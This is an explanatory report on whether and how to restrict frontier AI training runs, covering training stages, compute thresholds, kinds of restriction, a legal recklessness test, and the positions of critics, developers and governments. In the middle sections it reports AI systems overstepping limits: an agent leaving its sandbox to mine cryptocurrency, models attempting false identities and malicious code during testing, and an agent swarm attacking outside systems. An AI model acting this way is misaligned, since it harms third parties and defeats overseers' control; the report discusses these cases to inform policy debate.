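# Restricting frontier AI training: the charge of recklessness and the arguments for and against

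## What a frontier training run is, and what restricting one would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Recent examples come from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. A frontier training run trains a model meant to match or exceed them. In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Since then, scientists, legislators and some of the companies' own employees have argued that frontier training runs are reckless because they expose everyone to a danger that few people agreed to. The developers answer that they can do the work safely, that its benefits are large and that rivals would continue without them. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI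 were nevertheless asking for limits of some kind themselves.

### From raw text to a released model

A frontier model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages that often overlap.

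Staff first collect and clean the data. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training text for its Llama 3 family of models, released that year, was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions.

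Developers can partly predict the result of such a run before they start it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing power grow. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, cuts the error by about 5%. Meta used such regularities when it trained several small models on a candidate mix of data to predict how a large one would perform. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. But the curves forecast only average error, and models with the same average error can have many different sets of skills. New capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, as the *International AI Safety Report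 2026* notes, so a developer may know quite precisely how well its next model will predict text without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Post-training follows pretraining. Some of it is more imitation, on a smaller set of better examples. The rest is largely reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in capability has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and a smaller share from increasing their size. A rule that covers only pretraining would therefore leave one of the main sources of progress unrestricted.

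The company's own staff often use the finished model before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on internal uses that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. It cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and OpenAI's statement that researchers used its coding agent Codex to debug the training run for Codex releases. The stages therefore form more of a loop than a line, with one model helping to build the next. The company releases the model last, either through a paid service or as downloadable weights.

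### Harm before any customer sees the model

Car crash tests and clinical drug trials protect the people who use the product, so it makes sense to run them just before sale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that powerful AI is different because merely possessing a model or using it in-house can endanger outsiders.

Theft is possible as soon as training has produced weights worth stealing. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the model. METR calls training much less reversible than release because a company can end the danger from public or internal use by withdrawing the service or forbidding its staff to use the model, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights.

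RL adds another route, since a model that practises tasks with software tools can do things during training that nobody asked for. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called ROME, reports that the agent took unauthorised actions outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, including using chips to mine cryptocurrency. The first warning came from the security system rather than the training data, and staff initially took it for a configuration error or an outside intrusion.

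Evaluating a model can itself be risky. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, including attempts to create false online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Internal deployment adds further risks. An employee could misuse a model before its public safeguards are in place, and a model that pursued goals of its own would be working close to the company's most sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model could distort safety research, leave exploitable flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. In the last case, shutting down the original model would not undo the damage.

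Most of these are possibilities, and METR does not estimate how likely they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape human control in any lasting way. But developers no longer treat the matter as hypothetical. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Outsiders are poorly placed to check these risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A year later, Charnock and colleagues found that a California law and an EU code of practice touched on internal deployment but did not specify what developers should disclose.

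### How to count the size of a run

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one an addition or a multiplication of two numbers). Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for it:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict a token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. Kaplan and colleagues left out some smaller terms, chiefly the work of relating each token to the others in a long passage. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives a longer formula that includes these terms and keeps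 the factor of six.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, makes a good example because its figures are public. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the total Meta reports. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 1,200 years to do that many operations. Twenty thousand such machines, perfectly coordinated, would take about three weeks, which is why frontier training takes place in very large data centres.

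Two things complicate writing a rule in FLOP. First, many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation must count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion per token would count as a 50-billion-parameter model. Second, the formula covers only pretraining. It omits the attempts a model generates during RL, discarded experiments, and the computing that went into a larger "teacher" model whose answers a smaller one imitates. This imitation, called distillation, lets a developer produce a capable model with far fewer FLOP than its capability would suggest.

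### Who can afford one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that such a small group is comparatively easy to identify in law, without a great expansion of the state.

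The group of possible entrants is wider than these five developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and other inputs to AI, estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Around mid-2025 it had counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold used in the EU's AI Act, including models from ByteDance and Huawei in China and Mistral in France. Frontier training compute has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times Llama's total. No model exceeded 10^26 FLOP before February 2025, but Epoch AI projected from past trends that around 30 would by the start of 2027. A threshold that covers only a few very large models when a legislature adopts it will cover dozens soon afterwards.

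Most of these totals are outside estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts of their recent closed models, so Epoch AI often infers the compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP were off by that much, the true figure could be as low as about 4.5 × 10^25 or as high as 2.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI gave no estimate for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A compute threshold therefore depends on developers reporting their own totals, or on someone having the right to inspect their records.

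### Five kinds of restriction

People who want to restrict frontier training want rather different things, and the debate often runs them together.

A pause is a temporary stop to training above some level, and it becomes a moratorium when an agreement or law imposes it on everyone. A pause needs a condition or a date for starting again, and much of the disagreement about pauses is over the condition.

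Licensing requires a developer to obtain a regulator's permission before training or releasing a covered model. To get it, the developer must persuade the regulator that the training or release is safe.

Mandatory testing requires developers to check their models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to let others do so. Unless the rule also sets a standard that models must meet, a developer can report an alarming result and proceed.

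Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. It requires a measure of speed, such as yearly growth in training compute, and agreement on how fast is too fast.

A permanent ban forbids training above a given level, with no provision for resuming. Its supporters have to show that no foreseeable safety work would make models trained above that level acceptable, which is harder than showing that the work is unfinished.

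Pausing and pacing can overlap in practice. According to OpenAI's later explanation, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls while holding back certain larger RL runs for longer. The first step was a pause by one company, and the rest looks more like pacing.

The risks a restriction can address depend on the stage at which it applies. A licence to train can address theft, misuse by insiders and a model that misbehaves in training, none of which a licence to release addresses. The developers' safety policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically provide for tests during training and before and after deployment. METR wants companies to test models before widespread internal use at the latest.

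A restriction could be triggered by a training run's compute or by the model's capabilities. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before it begins, but FLOP are only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national requirements based on them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until much of the training is done, and by then the partly trained model could already be stolen. A regulator who wants to act early more or less has to use compute, or a forecast, as a first filter.

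### Recklessness as a yardstick

Whether any of these restrictions is warranted depends partly on whether the charge of recklessness holds. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have used as a template for their criminal law, a person who acts recklessly "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that some harm will result. The disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. Applying this definition to frontier training means asking whether the risk is substantial, whether the developers know of it, whether it is justified, and whether their precautions are adequate.

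There is no numerical threshold for a substantial risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state provision modelled on the Code, acknowledges that precision here is impossible. The Code refers to the risk's "nature and degree", so a small chance of an enormous harm could arguably qualify. The harm also does not have to occur first. According to model jury instructions from New Jersey Courts, the state applies the same definition in an offence that consists of creating a risk of serious injury to five or more people.

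The test for recklessness is subjective, a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains, so the defendant must actually have known of the risk. Someone who should have known but did not is negligent instead. A developer who sincerely believes that safeguards have made the danger negligible therefore has a partial defence, because they are not consciously disregarding a substantial risk, though their belief may still be negligent. A developer who publicly says the danger is high and trains anyway cannot use that defence and must rely on justification and precautions.

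Whether a risk is justified is an objective question, so the developer's own opinion does not settle it. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Code's drafters as saying that taking even a substantial risk may not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose, and their example is a surgeon. Developers make the same kind of argument when they point to cures for disease or to the danger of leaving the field to less careful rivals. The comparison is weakest on consent, because a surgeon's patient has normally agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it, while most of the people exposed to the risk of a frontier training run have had no say.

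The question about precautions comes from the "gross deviation" clause. It is the hardest to apply because the clause presupposes a settled standard of conduct, and the industry is too young to have one. Comparing a developer with its competitors, with its own published promises, or with other hazardous industries can give three different answers. METR made the last comparison when it pointed out that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens must have strong security long before anyone deploys their work.

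This report uses the four questions to assess an argument. Answering "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others would not show that anyone broke a law. The Code is a template and has no legal force until a state enacts it. A conviction would also require a specific offence, a particular defendant and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

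## What critics, developers and governments say

Recklessness requires knowledge of the risk, so the developers' public statements are evidence on the charge as well as part of the debate. Some people want frontier training to stop. Others, now including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, want it to slow down, while the US government and some companies intend to continue. Other critics worry less about the speed than about who sets it.

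### The case for stopping

The best-known demand for a stop is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its 31,810 signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

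The signatories objected to the lack of public consent as well as the danger. They wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even the creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide for everyone whether to take that risk. They put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only when they had well-justified confidence that the risks were manageable. The six-month pause was meant for writing shared safety protocols, overseen by outside experts, that would make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal courts, and it is very demanding for a technology whose makers cannot fully explain how it works. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied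 that this point had come.

The letter did not bring about a pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the scientist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the letter, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

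Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, did not sign either. He explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the problem and asked for too little to solve it. He was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than people, and he did not think a short delay would make anyone ready for that. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs altogether, and argued that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. That conclusion follows if, as he believes, everyone will die otherwise. For someone who puts the danger at one or two per cent, accepting that nuclear risk could easily be worse than letting the training runs go ahead.

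In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another appeal, this time without a time limit. The signatories of its Statement on Superintelligence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015.

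The new demand is narrower than the old one in one respect, because it targets a future kind of system rather than everything above GPT-4. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, as denying that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He says it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. But AI scientists disagree so widely that requiring broad consensus before lifting the prohibition could keep it in force indefinitely. Supporters can reply that disagreement among experts about whether a technology is safe is a reason not to build it.

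In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated development. Tegmark said this meant 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under stricter rules. The 64% is a better guide to public opinion, though a campaigning organisation released the poll.

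By September 2026 several current employees of AI companies had endorsed a bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal safety rules existed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both had something to lose by speaking, but two statements are little evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

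Libertarian critics object to the power that somebody would need to enforce a stop. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman describe the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. In their view, the concentration of power that the 2023 signatories feared in companies would reappear in a government department. The comparison has some merit, but a department answers to elected politicians and courts in a way that a company's board does not.

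### The case for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

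The signatories started from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways that are hard to predict. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested a political reason. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had itself been restricting frontier models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The vagueness probably also helped to attract signatures, because someone who wants to slow down next month and someone who only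 wants the option in five years could both sign.

Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which begins by defending his view that a pause made little sense in 2023. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023, he argues, could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so there was hardly any misbehaviour to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails. He thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

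This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it implies that the same delay is worth more later than earlier, provided it does not come too late. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time to set up new regulators, auditors, liability rules and a system for tracking large concentrations of computing power. All of these are slow to set up, and none requires a dangerous model to experiment on. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself now writes that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. A pause in 2023 might have left governments better prepared even if it had taught researchers little about alignment.

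Amodei writes that two things changed his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident of July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but he fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He calls this a worry and gives no calculation for the date or the sum.

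He proposes embedding evaluators in every frontier company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe they could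 not.

The first reason is an objection to stopping alone and is much weaker against a pause that includes China. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one research group argue that governments could sustain a global halt to frontier training for a decade or more, because so few firms can supply the parts of an advanced AI chip. The second reason shows that delay has drawbacks, but not that they outweigh the danger. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, which Amodei supports only in outline. In his view, the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed. With the right choices, he writes, they can make the risks very small.

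In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it cannot. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei's answer would show whether he disagrees with the people who want to stop about diplomacy and verification or about the size of the risk.

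Others think the pace Amodei proposes is still too fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposals would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where the driver needs to brake and not just ease off the accelerator. That comparison presupposes that everyone knows where the danger is, whereas Amodei's case for pacing depends on developers finding it before they reach it.

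OpenAI has moved in much the same direction. In a statement of principles, it argues for evolving limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. It also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The company says shared standards matter because, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, it accepted a real competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable rules.

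### The race to the top

Amodei says frontier AI is dangerous, but he defends Anthropic's decision to build it with the idea of a "race to the top". He argues that a company which behaves responsibly and still succeeds puts pressure on others to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such refusals, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

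There is some evidence that one company's safety commitment can prompt others to follow. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised the same for OpenAI within a day. But Zvi notes that in practice neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also accelerates the field. Zvi makes this the central objection, arguing that Anthropic's success draws rivals into the race for capabilities as well as the one for safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In a footnote, Amodei says the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and Zvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to lead. Amodei believes that his company's record vindicates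 the strategy. But settling the matter would require knowing how safety and speed would have developed if Anthropic had never existed, which neither he nor his critics can observe.

Competitors also don't have to slow down when one developer does. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the November essay, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first.

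### The case for carrying on

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. He said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins." Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026) reports the remark approvingly and adds commentator Scott Jennings's view that China will not slow down whatever Americans do.

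Trump's refusal was less complete than it sounded. His administration had already delayed some models, as the export-control cases show. In November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that recommended steps like his own and to plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The administration has been willing to control who gets a model and when, but not to fall behind.

Beijing is no more enthusiastic about Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the plan has been described in China as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, said it aimed to preserve American hegemony. Amodei had proposed combining pacing with tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that the democracies could slow down without losing their lead. Those limits make the plan much harder for Beijing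 to accept, though they also make it easier to defend in Washington.

Another argument for continuing development is that AI brings benefits. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on further advances a profound mistake. In his statement for ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said the benefits are already tangible, while many of the direst risks remain speculative. He therefore wanted safety work to proceed alongside development, and argued that a US ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks. In November Castro warned in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026)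 that progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might combine to constrain the pace of development.

The benefits are a serious consideration, including for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. But Castro's comparison is uneven, because the tangible benefits come from models that already exist, and a halt to new training would leave those in use. Rodriguez makes this point and adds that people have barely begun to exploit existing models. A pause would forgo the extra benefits of models nobody has yet trained, and those benefits are predictions about future AI, just as the risks are.

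Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each developer can judge for itself when to hold back. But Meta delayed only the launch, which does not address the risks of theft and internal deployment.

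The scientific sceptics go further and say the danger itself is overstated. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead Meta's AI research, holds that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something that current methods cannot produce. His claim bears less on Amodei's nearer fear of a swarm of agents that hijacks computers, because the swarm could be good enough at hacking without matching people at everything else.

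Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against restriction on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time to find and correct problems. They would rather make society more resilient than impose drastic controls, which they warn would concentrate power and make matters worse if AI does turn out to be normal. This is probably the most developed argument against restricting training, and it has a lot of historical support. It is weakest when applied to AI developers themselves. A frontier company can use a new model in its own research long before a hospital or a bank would trust it, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against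 what happens inside the company.

### The case for distrusting the speakers

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the terms. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise its voluntary commitments whenever they became inconvenient. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

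Karpf's most concrete criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they are not independent if the money comes from people invested in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

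Amodei answers part of this in the November essay, where he now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the essay's proposals but thought Anthropic's lobbying didn't match them. Common Dreams reports his claim that the company had supported only one federal bill, an October industry draft that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only where catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggested testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

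Business critics fear the opposite, that regulation will be too strong and that incumbents will write it. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy but had not asked who would oversee the officials with the power to shut it down. He argued, in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let those laboratories shut out new competitors. Most such rules would not apply to a start-up that does not train frontier models, so his argument is more persuasive for companies trying to build those models than for his own. But the cost of developing a leading system already keeps most potential entrants out.

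Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell rejected the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, even though the first piece of evidence cited in it was their own paper on the harms of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). According to The Indian Express, they and others argued that the signatories ignored the misuse of AI that was already happening and concentrated on hypothetical future threats. This is not quite fair, since the signatories mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and asked for liability rules and labels on synthetic content. But the critics were right about the main demand, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have done nothing about the harm done by GPT-4 and smaller systems.

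Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. Amodei spoke at Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and published his second essay eleven days later. Warning that a product is almost too powerful to control may help to sell shares in it, and limiting the pace of development favours whoever is ahead. Among opponents of limits, Trump wants a national lead, Meta has models to sell, and LeCun has founded a company that pursues a different route to AI. Those who want to halt development also have backers. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), an openly partisan attack, repeats a claim that ControlAI, the London campaign group that consulted on the Sanders-Casar bill, takes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. As an investor, he seems to have little to gain from a bill that would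 halt much of Anthropic's work.

Someone's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their claims and to give less weight to those that nobody can check, but it does not make their arguments wrong. Karpf's question about the evaluators' pay would be a good one even if Anthropic were a charity, and Amodei's description of the Hugging Face incident should be judged by the evidence from the investigation.

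### What statements can prove

Developers' own statements leave little doubt that they know of the risk. Amodei wrote in September that building AI too fast "is reckless", and he listed loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. OpenAI accepts that superintelligence might escape human control even if its developers align it perfectly. Zuckerberg admitted much less when he acknowledged safety and security concerns about one model, so the evidence of knowledge is stronger against some developers than others.

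The same statements cannot show how large the risk is. Scholz thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, while Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and both work for frontier companies. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". It says that shortly afterwards an Anthropic researcher resigned because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The two judgements need not conflict, because one concerns Anthropic's models and the other concerns the whole field over ten years. But readers cannot choose between them by asking who is sincere. The 134,015 signatures do not help either, because they show how many people are worried but not why.

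They also do not settle whether the developers disregard the danger. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic spends money and time reducing it. That defence would fail if the remaining risk were large, or if the precautions were much weaker than the essays suggest.

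## Estimates of the risk, and whether it could be worth taking

Nobody can measure the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, so the available figures are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He considers the risk from present models low, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave no date for his estimate, while Williams's covers the next three years and assumes that governments do not regulate and the companies do not slow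 down together.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. She is right that the forecasts are short on detail. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, adds in the same article that a design for a deadly virus is far from a working virus, because making one takes many delicate steps in the right order. But companies and governments must decide about training runs before anyone can test the forecasts, and a decision to go ahead also relies on a guess, namely that the risk is tolerable. Katja Grace, who runs the longest series of surveys on the question, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that any policy on a new technology is implicitly a bet on such guesses.

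### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has surveyed authors from the main AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the most general version of the question, which 1,321 people answered. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Both numbers include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so neither is an estimate of extinction alone.

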